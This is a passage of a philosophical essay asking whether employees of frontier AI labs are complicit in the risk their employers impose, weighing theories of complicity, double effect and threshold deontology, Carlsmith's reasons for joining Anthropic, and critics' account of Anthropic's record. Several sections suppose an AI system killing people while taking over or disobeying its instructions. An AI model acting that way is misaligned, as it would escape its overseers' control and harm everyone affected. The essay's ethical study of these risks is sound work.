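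MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but he thinks many people in controversial jobs are not like George. Some have no deep commitment against the work, and others have misunderstood their commitment. Someone who hates petrochemical companies because they damage the climate may find that she can protect the climate best by working for one and donating her salary. MacAskill compares her to Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Marx.

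This is a good reply for anyone committed to an outcome. An engineer who joins a lab because she wants humanity to survive, and who does make that more likely, has not betrayed herself. But the reply doesn't help someone who is committed to not building such systems. George may care both about how many weapons there are and about not making them himself. If so, he isn't mistaken about what he values, and the fact that his rival would make more weapons addresses only his concern about their number.

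A blunter reply is that George keeps his integrity while other people suffer the consequences. If his rival's zeal leads to deadlier weapons, George's integrity will be no comfort to the victims. Williams considers a similar charge, that such a refusal is self-indulgent squeamishness. He answers that anyone who makes this charge is only inviting us to see George's feelings as a utilitarian would, as unpleasant experiences to weigh against other things. To George, those feelings express the judgement that the work is wrong, and he still has to decide whether that judgement is correct.

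But Williams does not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his companion story, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, and offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, a visiting botanist, will shoot the other one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should do it. Jim knows that nineteen people will live if he agrees, whereas George has only an older colleague's word about what a rival would do over many years, and no one can say how many lives are at stake.

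An engineer who knew that 9,000 more people would die if her rival took the job would be much more like Jim. In practice she has an estimate, which depends on guesses about the rival, the lab and the technology, and often comes from someone who is trying to hire her.

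## Causing deaths and taking part in what causes them

George would not have killed anyone by working in the weapons laboratory, and most employees of a frontier lab will not kill anyone either. One commenter in the 2024 exchange defended most of Anthropic's staff by saying that they only participate in a process that might cause deaths. Taken literally, this implies premise (3), that employees take part in imposing the risk. The defence works only if taking part in a deadly process is much less bad than killing, or is sometimes not wrong at all.

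### Killing, enabling, contributing and belonging

Kutz (2000) opens a chapter of *Complicity* with a bank robbery planned by two partners. One recruits a driver who knows he is taking part in a robbery but not that the target is a bank. The other buys a shotgun from a dealer who should have checked the buyer's police record but did not. A guard dies, and Kutz asks whom a prosecutor may include in saying that "they" did it.

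The man who shot the guard killed him. The dealer unknowingly enabled the killing, and the driver contributed to a joint activity in which someone died. Suppose another member of the gang stayed at home that day. Unless he helped in some other way, he seems to have nothing to answer for except belonging to the gang.

In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher Gardner (2007) makes some of these distinctions more precise. Many acts have a death among their consequences, but in his sense a person *causes* a death only if their contribution does not depend on some abnormal action or event along the way. A person *kills* only if they cause a death without contributing to a killing by someone else. If you hire a hitman, you cause the victim's death, but the hitman is the killer and you are his accomplice. The distinction does not depend on whether someone acts or fails to act. Someone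 who leaves a toddler locked in the house for a month without food kills her, whereas someone who fails to stop another person from poisoning her is at most an accomplice.

Someone can kill in this sense without intending to or even being at fault, so a lab whose system accidentally wiped out humanity could count as having killed everyone.

However, no single employee builds a frontier model. Gardner thinks that in many cases of this kind, the collective is the wrongdoer and its members are accomplices. On that view, the lab would be the killer and its researchers would be accomplices. That seems to offer the researchers little comfort, since the lab can act only through them.

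### Harm that passes through other people

Two of the commenter's three routes to mass death begin with a theft and depend on other people's choices. Quinn suggested that the doctrine of doing and allowing should not cover harms "remote from what we do" and more directly traceable to someone else's wrongdoing, and Woollard has considered a similar idea. If this is right, the especially strong reasons against doing harm may not apply to a lab whose stolen weights lead to a war.

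*The Paralysis Argument* rejects this idea. Foot remarked that "having someone killed is not strictly *killing* him", but immediately added that it seems just the same morally. MacAskill and Mogensen think that a word like "kill" often suggests direct involvement without strictly implying it. If you say that Charles Manson killed many people, your listeners may think he did it in person. People don't make this mistake when they hear that Hitler and Stalin killed millions, because they know that both acted through others. Our reluctance to say that a person "did" a harm may therefore reflect how English is used rather than a moral difference.

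MacAskill and Mogensen's main evidence is the Arms Trader case, in which you should refuse to arm a dictator even though a competitor will then make the sale. They say this is because, if you refuse, you are not an active party to the suffering of his victims. You can be an active party to that suffering only if harm the dictator chooses to inflict can also be harm you do.

This explanation may be right, but someone who thinks that only the dictator's men kill can still condemn the trader as their accomplice. The difference matters to an employee because, if harm done through others is fully her own doing, the constraint on killing applies to her at full strength. If she is only an accomplice, the reasons against her work may be weaker, and we need a theory of complicity to tell how much weaker.

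The trader also knows what his customer will do and sells to him anyway, whereas a lab does not choose to supply thieves. It is more like a man who keeps rifles in a badly locked shed in a town full of burglars. If a burglar shoots someone with one of them, the owner is to blame for carelessness, but he is not a murderer and hardly an accomplice. So harms that come about through theft support a weaker complaint than the Arms Trader case does, at least against a lab that takes reasonable care.

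### When the intermediary is an AI system

The remaining route is for the lab's own AI to kill people while taking over. By Gardner's definition, the lab is then the killer unless the AI counts as *someone* who kills. An escaped laboratory virus does not count, and neither would an AI that is just a complicated mechanism. Such an AI would be like the illusionist's box, where whoever presses the button is the killer.

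A system capable of taking over the world might understand what it was doing and be responsible for it. The lab would then be at most an accomplice. But this would mean that a lab could make itself less guilty of what its systems do by making them more autonomous, which is strange because their autonomy is a large part of the danger.

Another person's free choice seems to reduce our responsibility partly because we did not make them the sort of person who would choose that way. The arms trader did not shape the dictator's character, but a lab trains its model and so gives it the dispositions on which it acts. The lab may have tried to give it different dispositions, but it then released or used a powerful system without knowing whether it had succeeded. An AI standing between the researchers and the victims therefore excuses the researchers less than a person would.

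The deaths might also be an accident that nobody intended. Someone can be complicit in a wrong even when nobody means any harm, though the familiar accomplices help people who mean to do wrong, such as robbers and dictators. Suppose a passenger urges a drunk friend to drive faster, and the friend hits a cyclist. Neither wanted anyone to get hurt, but the driver did wrong by driving dangerously, and the passenger was already taking part in that before the cyclist appeared. If premise (2) is true, the lab similarly does wrong by imposing the risk, and an employee can take part in that while sincerely hoping that nobody dies.

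Such people are less likely to count as accomplices under criminal law. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, explains that American law usually requires an accomplice to act with the purpose of helping the crime, while British law requires only that he know his acts will tend to help. His main example is a group of US government lawyers whose memoranda, written after the attacks of 2001, gave cover for torturing detainees. Some of the abuse at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq, seems to have gone beyond what official policy allowed. The lawyers would be complicit in that abuse too under American law only if the standard were lowered to recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk. Kutz sees strong arguments against lowering it that far, but he thinks that if it should ever be lowered, it should be in a case like this, where the risk was very great and the people involved were very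 aware of it. Employees who put the chance of human extinction above 10% meet both conditions at least as well as the lawyers did.

### Whether an accomplice must make a difference

An employee whom the lab could easily replace may say that she has not contributed to anything, because the same systems would exist without her. The airmen who firebombed Dresden in the Second World War could have said the same. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, about 1,000 planes with 8,000 crewmen took part and probably killed 35,000 civilians in one night, without bringing victory any closer. If only 999 planes had flown, just as many people would have died. So if people are accountable only for the effects they produce, no crewman is accountable for any of the deaths. Kutz points out that nobody would then be accountable for what we do together.

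He concludes that people who intentionally do their part in a joint activity are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part affects the result. On this view, each airman is accountable for the raid because he set out to do his part in it.

In the later article, Kutz supports this view with a case from New Zealand. A man called Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. By his own account, he decided to stand watch outside it without telling them. Someone else shouted a warning when the police came. The burglary was over when Larkin arrived, so the court convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. But Kutz argues that Larkin would have been an accomplice if he had come in time, even though the burglars did not know he was there and he did nothing for them. On Kutz's view, it is enough that Larkin's help could have made a difference.

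Gardner disagrees. He starts from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous man may let the lie come into the world, "but not through me". Gardner does not see how a wrong can come into the world through someone who has contributed nothing to it. He thinks accomplices make a difference to the world, as principals (those who commit the wrong themselves) do, but they make it by affecting what the principals do. Someone who tries to help and fails may have acted badly, but he is not an accomplice, just as someone who tries to murder and fails is not a murderer.

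This excuses the replaceable employee less than it seems to, because a contribution need not be indispensable to count. If a burglar uses your crowbar, you have helped him, even if he could have broken a window instead. Gardner makes a similar point about the arms dealer who pleads that somebody else would make the sale. The dealer's sales displace his competitors', but he may not simply offset one against the other, because only his own sales are his to justify. He could cite his competitors' sales in his defence if he sold weapons *in order to* prevent them, which arms dealers rarely do. A researcher can therefore appeal to what a more careless rival would have done if she joined the lab to keep that rival out, but not if she joined for the salary, even though the effects may be exactly the same.

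Kutz replies that not every difference an accomplice makes is a contribution. If you give a murderer a red shirt to wear in place of his green one, you change the murder but do nothing to bring it about. This is a fair point, but it only makes Gardner's standard for complicity harder to meet. It does not explain why somebody who contributes nothing should count as an accomplice.

*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) presses that objection. When we hold someone to account for an event, we assume that their actions and intentions are part of the explanation for it. Without that assumption, it is hard to see the point of holding them to account. Larkin does not pass this test, but the Dresden crews arguably do, because their bombs are part of the explanation for the fire, even though slightly fewer bombs would have had the same effect.

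The two accounts will therefore usually agree about a lab's employees and disagree only about those whose work happens to contribute nothing. Suppose a researcher spends two years on a new way of training models, it turns out to be useless, and the lab learns nothing from the failure. She is complicit in the danger of the systems the lab builds by other methods according to Kutz's standard, but not according to Gardner's, even though she tried to contribute to them. This difference hardly matters for people still deciding whether to take a job, since they expect their work to succeed.

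English law seems to take a sensible middle course. According to *The Contribution of Complicity* (Dyson, 2022), someone who assists or encourages a crime is complicit only if they contribute significantly to it, but the crime need not depend on their contribution.

### Degrees of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) grade complicity by four things: how bad the main wrong is, how far the helper is responsible for her own contribution, how much she contributes or might contribute, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A theory that only sorts people into accomplices and others would treat the driver in the bank robbery like the man who planned it. In their view, knowingly contributing to the wrong is enough to make the helper complicit, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose or act jointly with him.

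*What is complicity?* writes their framework as an equation:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

The size of the contribution depends partly on how close it is to the harm and whether it can be reversed. Firing the rifle in an assassination is closer than obtaining it. It also matters whether someone made the plan or only went along with it, and whether she did so eagerly or reluctantly.

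Taken literally, the equation gives a surprising result. Let the badness of a burglary be 1. A lookout who is fully responsible (1), contributes a tenth of what it takes (0.1) and half shares the burglars' purpose (0.5) scores 0.1 + 0.5, or 0.6. Now suppose that endangering eight billion people is 10,000 times as bad as a burglary, which seems an understatement. A cook at the lab who knows about the danger, contributes one part in 10,000 and doesn't care whether the lab succeeds scores 1, so he would be more to blame than the lookout, which is hard to believe. One could ignore contributions below a certain size, as English law does by requiring a significant contribution, but Glover's bandits, who each stole a single bean from every bowl, show the risk of ignoring too much.

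Catholic moral theologians have an older scheme, which puts more weight on intention. A person *formally* cooperates with a wrong if she intends it, whether as an end or as a means, and they always forbid this. She *materially* cooperates if she foresees that she will help but does not intend the wrong. Material cooperation is immediate if she takes part in the wrongful act itself, and theologians mostly forbid that too when the wrong is grave. It is mediate if she only supplies something that the wrongdoer uses. She may do that if she has a good enough reason, which must be stronger the graver the wrong is, the closer her help comes to it and the more the wrongdoer depends on her.

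Fear of losing one's job does not always excuse helping someone do wrong. In 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a servant commits no mortal sin if he knowingly carries a ladder so that his master can climb through a window and violate a young woman, as long as he does it for fear of being mistreated or dismissed.

Formal cooperation with a frontier lab is hard to identify. Nobody there intends the danger, but many people intend the lab to train systems they know are dangerous. If training those systems is the wrongful act, these people cooperate formally. A theologian might object that they intend the training only as useful research, not as something dangerous. But by that reasoning nobody could formally cooperate with any reckless act, yet a passenger who tells his drunk friend to drive faster surely does.

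### A danger that may never materialize

Kutz shows that the law sometimes finds people guilty of trying to help with a killing even when nobody is killed. This bears on whether lab staff could be complicit if no catastrophe ever happens. In an American case of 1894, a judge called Tally learned that his brothers-in-law had gone to kill a man named Ross and that someone had sent Ross a telegram to warn him. Tally wired the telegraph operator not to deliver it, and the brothers killed Ross. The court held that Tally was guilty if he had deprived Ross of "a single chance of life", even if Ross might not have used it. In an invented variant, Tally's message never gets through and Ross leaves town unharmed. Some American states would still convict Tally of attempted murder.

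But Tally wanted Ross dead. A lab's employees do not want anyone dead, so they cannot be convicted of attempting to help with a killing. The case against them has to be that imposing the risk is itself a wrong, as premise (2) states. If a man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger even when the gun doesn't fire, then whoever handed the man the bullet is complicit in that wrong, even though nobody died.

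On this understanding, all the accounts can cover a catastrophe that never happens. Kutz can say that the staff intentionally took part in a dangerous project. Gardner's causal requirement is met, because an engineer who helps build a dangerous system contributes to the danger. Lepora and Goodin explicitly include contributions that someone might make, and the Catholic scheme already judges formal cooperation by intention rather than results.

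Someone who rejects premise (2) and thinks that only actual killing is wrong will say that a researcher only risks becoming complicit. If the lab has a one in 8,000 chance of killing everyone, she has at most a one in 8,000 chance of becoming an accomplice. That is still a reason against the job, but the objection cannot rely on premise (4) alone and needs an argument about how to weigh such a chance.

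### Five jobs at a lab

If premises (1) and (2) are true, a lab does wrong by building systems that might kill everyone. The table applies the four accounts to five employees of such a lab. The entries are approximate, and some depend on facts that differ from lab to lab.

| Job | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin | Catholic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Complicit | Complicit | High degree | Formal |
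| Recruiter of researchers | Complicit | Complicit, through those he hires | Fairly high degree | Formal |
| Security engineer | Complicit | Depends on what her work makes possible | Low to middling degree | Material, mediate |
| Alignment researcher | Complicit | Depends on what her work makes possible | Low to middling degree | Material, mediate |
| Cook | Probably not complicit | Barely complicit, if at all | Minimal degree | Material, remote |

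The pretraining researcher works on the first and largest stage of training, when a model acquires most of its general abilities. No account excuses her. If an AI takeover caused the deaths, she could not claim to have been only an accomplice to a human killer, unless that killer was the company. No human would be closer to the deaths than she and her colleagues. The defence that staff "only participate" is therefore weakest for the people who build the systems and for a takeover, the route to those deaths that they fear most.

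The recruiter doesn't work on models himself, but he deliberately persuades other people to do so. Suppose he fills twenty research posts a year, and two would have stayed empty without him. His work then adds as much to the lab's progress as two researchers do. Under the Catholic scheme, he may be more culpable than people who work much more closely with the models, because he intends those he hires to do the dangerous work. If he hires only for the safety teams, his case is more like that of the people on those teams.

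The security engineer protects the lab's secrets and model weights, so she works directly against two of the commenter's three routes. But if the lab's rules forbid a dangerous training run until security is good enough, she also helps make that run possible. Gardner's account at least raises the right question, which is whether she has contributed to imposing the danger or only reduced it.

The same question applies to the alignment researcher. Techniques that make a model do as it is told also make it easier to sell, and a lab that waits for its safety team's approval before each release relies on that team to release anything. If the lab would have released the same systems anyway and her work only makes them less likely to kill people, she contributes nothing to the danger. Two people with the same job title may therefore differ in whether they contribute to it. Kutz's account seems too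 blunt to capture this difference, since she intentionally takes part in the lab's joint project in either case. On his account, a navigator who joined the Dresden raid to keep the bombs off the hospitals would likewise be accountable for the raid. Perhaps he should be, but surely less than the man who planned it.

The cook makes a real but insignificant contribution by saving engineers the time it takes to go out for lunch. By Kutz's standard, how he sees his work matters more. A cook who thinks of himself as helping to build superintelligence is complicit, while one who makes the same soup for the wages is not. An engineer cannot escape complicity as easily by telling herself that she only solves mathematical puzzles, because *Complicity* also deals with people who refuse to see what their work contributes to. The second cook isn't refusing to see anything. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity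 and Moral Accountability*, distinguishes being responsible for the outcome of someone else's wrongdoing from being tainted by it, and either cook seems at most tainted.

So the claim that any staff member is complicit is false if it means that everyone on the payroll shares substantially in the wrong. Those who build the systems or recruit the builders do, and people in safety and security may or may not. Premise (3) needs narrowing, which a defender of the objection could readily accept.

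Premise (4) needs a larger change. As it stands, it forbids taking part in a grave wrong to any degree, which would rule out the cook's job if he contributes anything at all. In a more plausible version, the reasons against taking part get stronger as one's share in the wrong increases. But then the conclusion no longer always follows, because strong reasons on the other side might outweigh them. Lepora and Goodin accept this, holding that complicity is always wrong in itself but may still be the right choice.

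### Whether lab employees deserve stigma

In 2025, readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of discussing the dangers of AI, argued about whether to call lab employees bad people or to say only that they were doing wrong. One reader called for the courage to stigmatize everyone in the industry as evil, including those in safety roles, whose work he regarded as public relations. He wanted others to ostracize them until they quit and told the public what they knew. He pointed out that campaigns against slavery and landmines had relied on moral condemnation.

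Several people who agreed with him about the danger disagreed about the word "evil". One thought it right to tell a researcher that her work is evil, but wrong to call *her* evil for that alone. He cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some local hooligans, and his wife Berurya tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. Another said that most people at big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in human history and doing something that deontological morality forbids. After the discussion turned to Adolf Eichmann, an alignment researcher at OpenAI found its tone abhorrent and doubted that such tactics would change anyone's mind.

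An engineer who works on model capabilities at Anthropic argued that working at an AI lab requires less of a failure of character than working at a tobacco company, even though the lab can do much more damage. His critic replied that tobacco kills about eight million people a year and superintelligence could kill eight billion. The critic thought tobacco workers seem worse only because society has stigmatized their industry for decades.

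This comparison is between actual deaths and possible ones. A lab with a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone causes as many expected deaths as the tobacco industry causes in a year, and a lab with a one in 8,000 chance causes far fewer. Consent counts against the lab, since most of the people tobacco kills chose to smoke. But no informed person who works at a tobacco company today can doubt that its products kill, and that knowledge counts against the company.

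The engineer relied on this difference in belief. He did not think we should judge people by a calculation whose premises they reject, and gave the example of those who spread communism in the late nineteenth century, who he said were not unusually evil. He conceded that one might reasonably accuse many lab employees of negligence or wilful ignorance, which can be a serious moral failing, but he denied that this is the same as intending the harm. Another commenter answered that ignorance does not remove responsibility. In his example, if you work hard to elect a politician you believe is principled, and he turns out to be a sellout who causes thousands of deaths, you bear some responsibility for repairing the damage.

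The engineer is right that negligence is not malice, and "evil" is a poor word for people who mean well but have thought too little. But many lab employees, if they do wrong by staying, are reckless rather than negligent. A negligent person fails to notice a risk she should have noticed, whereas a reckless person notices the risk and takes it without a good enough reason. Employees who dismiss the danger without looking into it are negligent at worst. Hubinger and Marks have looked into it and told the public about it, so if they do wrong by staying, they are reckless. The same is true of the engineer, who said that he works at Anthropic because he thinks this reduces the danger on balance, and that there is about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake.

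## How a non-consequentialist could defend taking the job

The engineer who stays at Anthropic because he thinks staying lowers the danger on balance gives a reason any consequentialist could accept. Someone who believes in constraints needs to say more, because a constraint rules out some acts even when they would lower the danger. Suppose premises (1) and (2) are true, so the lab does wrong by imposing a grave risk on everyone alive. To justify working there, she must explain either why the constraint does not cover her work or why it is overridden in this case.

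### Opposing the risk from inside

A constraint on imposing risks does not forbid reducing the risks that others impose. A safety researcher can therefore deny premise (3), since her work reduces the risks her employer imposes on people. A doctor who treats the inmates of a brutal prison takes a salary from the people who run it, but few of us would say he takes part in the brutality.

We would think differently of the doctor if the interrogators waited for him to certify that a prisoner was fit for more interrogation. Safety researchers can be in a similar position, because a lab may hold a model back until they have made it safe enough to release. Suppose a new model has a 0.2% chance of killing everyone, and a researcher's work halves that chance.

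| | Expected deaths without her work | Expected deaths with her work |
|---|---|---|
| The lab would release the model either way | 16 million | 8 million |
| The lab would release only the safer model | 0 | 8 million |

If the lab is as likely as not to have gone ahead without her, her work does as much harm as good on average. A non-consequentialist should give more weight to the deaths she helps to cause than to those she prevents. If the deaths she helps to cause count twice as much, she needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the lab would have gone ahead without her. If they count six times as much, she needs to be about 86% sure.

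So the more reckless a lab is, the better the excuse its safety staff have, which is an uncomfortable result. But the table slightly understates their case, because it leaves out what rivals would do while the lab held back, and the possibility that a researcher finds a fault that keeps a model off the market. Her defence is much stronger if her findings can stop a release as well as permit one.

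Her reputation may also do harm. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith acknowledges that safety-minded people who join a lab can signal more approval of it than they feel, and so lead others to trust it too much. He published his reservations about Anthropic partly to prevent this, a precaution that a researcher who keeps her doubts to herself has not taken.

Even at its best, this defence covers only people whose work reduces the risk. A pretraining researcher needs a different one.

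### When enough is at stake

An absolute constraint on killing would forbid you to kill one person to save a billion, and few non-consequentialists can accept that. Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, hold that constraints bind us only until enough is at stake. Human extinction would meet that threshold if anything would. A lab could therefore admit that it breaks a constraint but argue that doing so is permissible to make a worse catastrophe less likely.

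Whether this works depends on what the threshold measures. If a constraint stops applying whenever an act saves at least a million lives on balance, the invented lab that lowers the danger from 10% to 9.9% passes easily, since it saves 8 million in expectation. But perhaps the lives saved must exceed the lives taken by some large ratio, such as a thousand to one. If the lab kills 198 million people in expectation who would otherwise have lived, and saves 206 million others, it falls far short of that ratio. To meet it while still saving 8 million on balance, the lab would have to lower its chance of killing people who would otherwise have lived to about one in a million.

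The ratio of people saved to people killed seems the better measure. It is hard to believe that a constraint that protects the walker in Rescue, where five lives are at stake, would permit a lab to kill almost as many people as it saves. But an employee's work might be justified even if her lab's is not. Contributing a little to a wrong is not as bad as committing it, so it should take less to justify. Saving 8,000 lives in expectation, by lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million, may be enough.

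The obvious objection is that every competing lab can say the same, and they cannot all be right. If a lab affects the danger only by taking business from others, it lowers the danger only if its systems are safer than those they replace, and the most careless lab's systems are not. But the staff of a careless lab may sincerely believe that they are more careful than their competitors.

The labs can also be jointly responsible for the emergency that each cites. One commentator guesses that if just Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped, dangerous AI would be delayed by five to ten years, because other developers largely follow their lead. The three together therefore cannot offer the excuse that each can truthfully give alone, that the other two would carry on without it.

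Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, noticed a related problem with thresholds. Suppose you may kill one person to save a thousand, but only 999 are in danger. You could then make the killing permissible by pushing one more person into danger. A race between labs can have a similar effect. Each lab that joins adds to the danger, which strengthens the others' case that they are averting a catastrophe.

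An appeal to necessity is awkward for Anthropic's founders in particular. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, argued at OpenAI for scaling up its language models as fast as possible while delaying their release. A critic of Anthropic uses her account to argue that Amodei and his colleagues, several of whom founded the company with him, brought products like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That is a guess about what Google and others would otherwise have done, but if it is right, the founders helped to create the emergency. Many legal systems deny or restrict the defence of necessity to people who are to blame for the emergency, and it is natural to think that morality does too. That would weaken the founders' defence, but not the defence of someone who joined in 2025.

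In an online argument about Anthropic, a critic compared starting another lab to founding a third political party in a country where the supporters of each of the two existing parties want to exterminate the other's. The new party would also want genocide but would have wiser people in charge. His opponent was completely comfortable with founding such a party, since it might make genocide less likely. It would matter a great deal what the founders planned to do in office. Their plan would be hard to object to if they meant to take votes from the other two parties and then refuse to kill anybody, and easy to object to if they meant to carry out a more careful genocide. A lab that builds the same dangerous systems as its rivals, with more precautions, falls somewhere in between, because it goes ahead with the dangerous act but may well kill nobody.

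### Foreseen but not intended

Under the doctrine of double effect, an act with a terrible side effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The agent intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not a means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one. Philosophers call this condition proportionality.

Lab employees easily meet the two conditions about intentions and means. Nobody at a lab wants people to die, and such deaths would not help the lab achieve anything. At worst, a lab is like the tactical bomber in the standard example, who destroys a weapons factory and foresees that people living nearby will die, rather than the terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale.

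The requirement that the act not be wrong in itself is harder to meet. If (2) is true, imposing the risk is wrong whatever anyone intends, so double effect cannot justify it. An employee who wants to use the doctrine must therefore replace (2) with a weaker principle that lets people impose a risk of unintended death if they have a proportionate reason. She will then find it hard to explain why the driver in Rescue must stop.

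She also has to say what benefits could be proportionate to a chance of killing everyone. Carlsmith does not think cures for diseases and greater prosperity, the obvious candidates, currently justify the danger. He thinks this is probably true even for someone who is entirely selfish or cares only about people now alive, because they would do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learn more about safety. An old person who may not live that long could reasonably disagree.

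If Carlsmith is right, the only good that might be proportionate is preventing a more careless developer from building advanced AI first. The employee then relies on the same claim about competitors as the threshold deontologist, but a smaller benefit would be enough for her, since the good only has to outweigh the harm, not exceed it a thousand times over. The lab in the example would pass this test because it saves 8 million lives on balance. For unintended deaths, this version of double effect gives much the same answer as consequentialism.

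Michael Walzer thought the traditional doctrine of double effect was too lenient. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that soldiers must try to reduce the harm to civilians, as well as avoid aiming at them, and must accept risks to themselves in doing so. He admired the Free French airmen who bombed targets in occupied France from a low altitude, which made their bombing more accurate but also more dangerous for them. By this standard, a lab would have to give up speed, revenue or market share to make its systems safer, and merely regretting the danger would not be enough. An employee who relies on double effect should be able to point to cases where the lab has made such sacrifices.

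### Working for posterity

The exception that MacAskill and Mogensen make in *The Paralysis Argument* for work on the long-run future might seem ideal for a safety researcher.

But they made the exception to deal with unforeseeable harms, and the danger from a frontier lab is foreseeable. Suppose you are driving to a meeting about preventing pandemics and find the walker from Rescue on the path. The exception lets you make the trip, but it surely doesn't let you run him over.

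One could extend it to foreseeable harms by weighing them against the good of the whole future. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 billion then saves ten lives in expectation. Even if killing is six times as bad as letting die, you may run over the walker if arriving on time lowers the chance of extinction by that much. Someone who accepts this has effectively given up the constraint.

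The exception is also so strict that a safety researcher could not spend her salary on herself unless doing so helped her work. Carlsmith does not claim to live like that. When a reader asked why he was comfortable accepting Anthropic shares, he mentioned the good he could do with the money, but also his own freedom and security, helping his family and perhaps having children. These personal reasons are good ones, but this defence does not allow them.

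### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith joined the company in November 2025, despite the danger he thought it posed. He was not certain he was right to go, but he thought it might be the best way for him to help, and that this was plausible enough to be worth trying.

His job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. There is a good argument that this work matters little for preventing an AI takeover, because the main danger comes from AIs that disobey such instructions, however well written. He gives this argument some weight, but he thinks that an obedient AI could still be dangerous if its instructions were bad, that an AI might obey only partly, and that the instructions also matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also wanted to see at first hand what he had been writing about.

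He believes that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. Frontier labs can do some things better than outsiders can, such as studying the most capable models, publishing evidence of alarming behaviour, setting standards for the industry and supporting regulation or a pause. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, and that this outweighs its contribution to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

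He points out several weaknesses in this reasoning himself. Comparing the world to one without Anthropic requires considering what its staff would be doing instead, and the company may do harm by gathering so many safety researchers in one place. He is also wary of any story in which the company does the right thing at crippling commercial cost. He is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic is good for the world.

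But he says that this is "not a decisive crux" for whether he should work there. He explains most fully in a footnote that, for a consequentialist, the main reason to avoid a harmful institution is that a new employee will usually strengthen whatever it is already doing, so she should expect to add to the harm. She may be an exception if her own work pushes in a good direction, but she has to examine her case closely and allow for bias, uncertainty and the traditional rules of thumb that advise against joining.

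Even if she passes that test, Carlsmith thinks two further questions remain. One is whether taking the job is deontologically permissible, and the other comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. On some theories, you should consider what would happen if everyone who reasons as you do took such a job, because they will probably choose as you do. On others, you should follow the policy you would have chosen before you knew your own place in the world. A consequentialist who accepts such a theory might refuse a job that would do good if she alone took it.

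Carlsmith leaves these questions open. He has a reasonably strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies, and at institutions he thinks are more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, are right to be there by all of these standards. His examples of people doing safety work at Anthropic include Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez. He concludes that if this intuition is reliable, it is not enough to argue that Anthropic does more harm than good and that nobody should work at such a place.

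The conclusion follows, but a lot depends on whether the intuition is reliable. A critic can reverse the argument and say that if it is wrong to take part in endangering everyone, then Carlsmith is mistaken about his friends. It is hard to judge people one likes and respects, and he does not say which deontological principle would justify their work. The most natural defence is that they oppose the danger from inside. This fits Hubinger, who leads alignment research, better than Carlsmith, whose work also helps make Claude a more attractive product.

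Carlsmith says more about the decision theory when he discusses whether Anthropic should shut down. One might compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing but all would do better if none did. Perhaps Anthropic should then act as it wants every lab to act. Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they will press ahead whatever anyone else does, so they are not reasoning in the same way and would not match Anthropic's restraint.

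That answer is reasonable for the company but works less well for him. Other safety-minded people deciding whether to join Anthropic probably do reason much as he does. If they all join, the company gets most of the field's talent, and if they all refuse, it may have to explain why nobody who takes the danger seriously will work for it. Carlsmith worries about the concentration of talent, but says he is mostly just accepting that he will add to it.

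One reader thought Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic and could not understand how he had reached the opposite conclusion. The reader wanted him to campaign for an international treaty instead and accused him, not quite fairly, of ignoring that option. Carlsmith supports a global halt to superintelligence until people know far more about making it safe, but he doubts that everyone should work only on that, and he thinks people inside the labs can help bring it about. He does not explain why he would do less good outside the labs, saying only that he would rather not discuss the alternatives.

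### Anthropic's record

Each of these defences is weaker if Anthropic can't be relied on to hold back when doing so would hurt the company, and its critics say it can't. According to one detailed account, two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its rivals on most of the common benchmarks.

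The same critic accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety policy. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. It dropped this promise from later versions without announcing the change. In May 2025, a week before releasing a model that required stronger security, the company decided that this security need not stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights.

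Anthropic also asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it or disclose that they had agreed to this. It changed this practice in 2024, after outsiders found out. That year it also lobbied against parts of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, including penalties for companies that had not yet caused harm. The critic says Anthropic asked for nine changes and got five in full and three in part, but never formally supported the bill.

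Carlsmith briefly considers most of these complaints. If Anthropic made a promise about the frontier and broke it, he thinks that was bad and a reason to doubt its other promises. But the company made sacrifices to hold back at first, which suggests to him that its reluctance was sincere, and he thinks benefiting from sincere reluctance and later overcoming it is different from breaking a promise. He calls the secret agreements bad. He had not studied the changes to the safety policy in detail and thought they might have been reasonable, but they reminded him how little one can rely on voluntary rules.

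The critic sets out to show that Anthropic is untrustworthy and relies partly on anonymous sources, so readers should not treat every allegation as established. The allegations also don't prove that another lab would behave better, and the critic thinks the others are worse. But a non-consequentialist has two reasons to care about Anthropic's record. Breaking a promise is wrong in itself on most non-consequentialist views, and a company that has dropped inconvenient commitments is more likely to drop the next one, perhaps when much more depends on it.

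### Knowing when to leave

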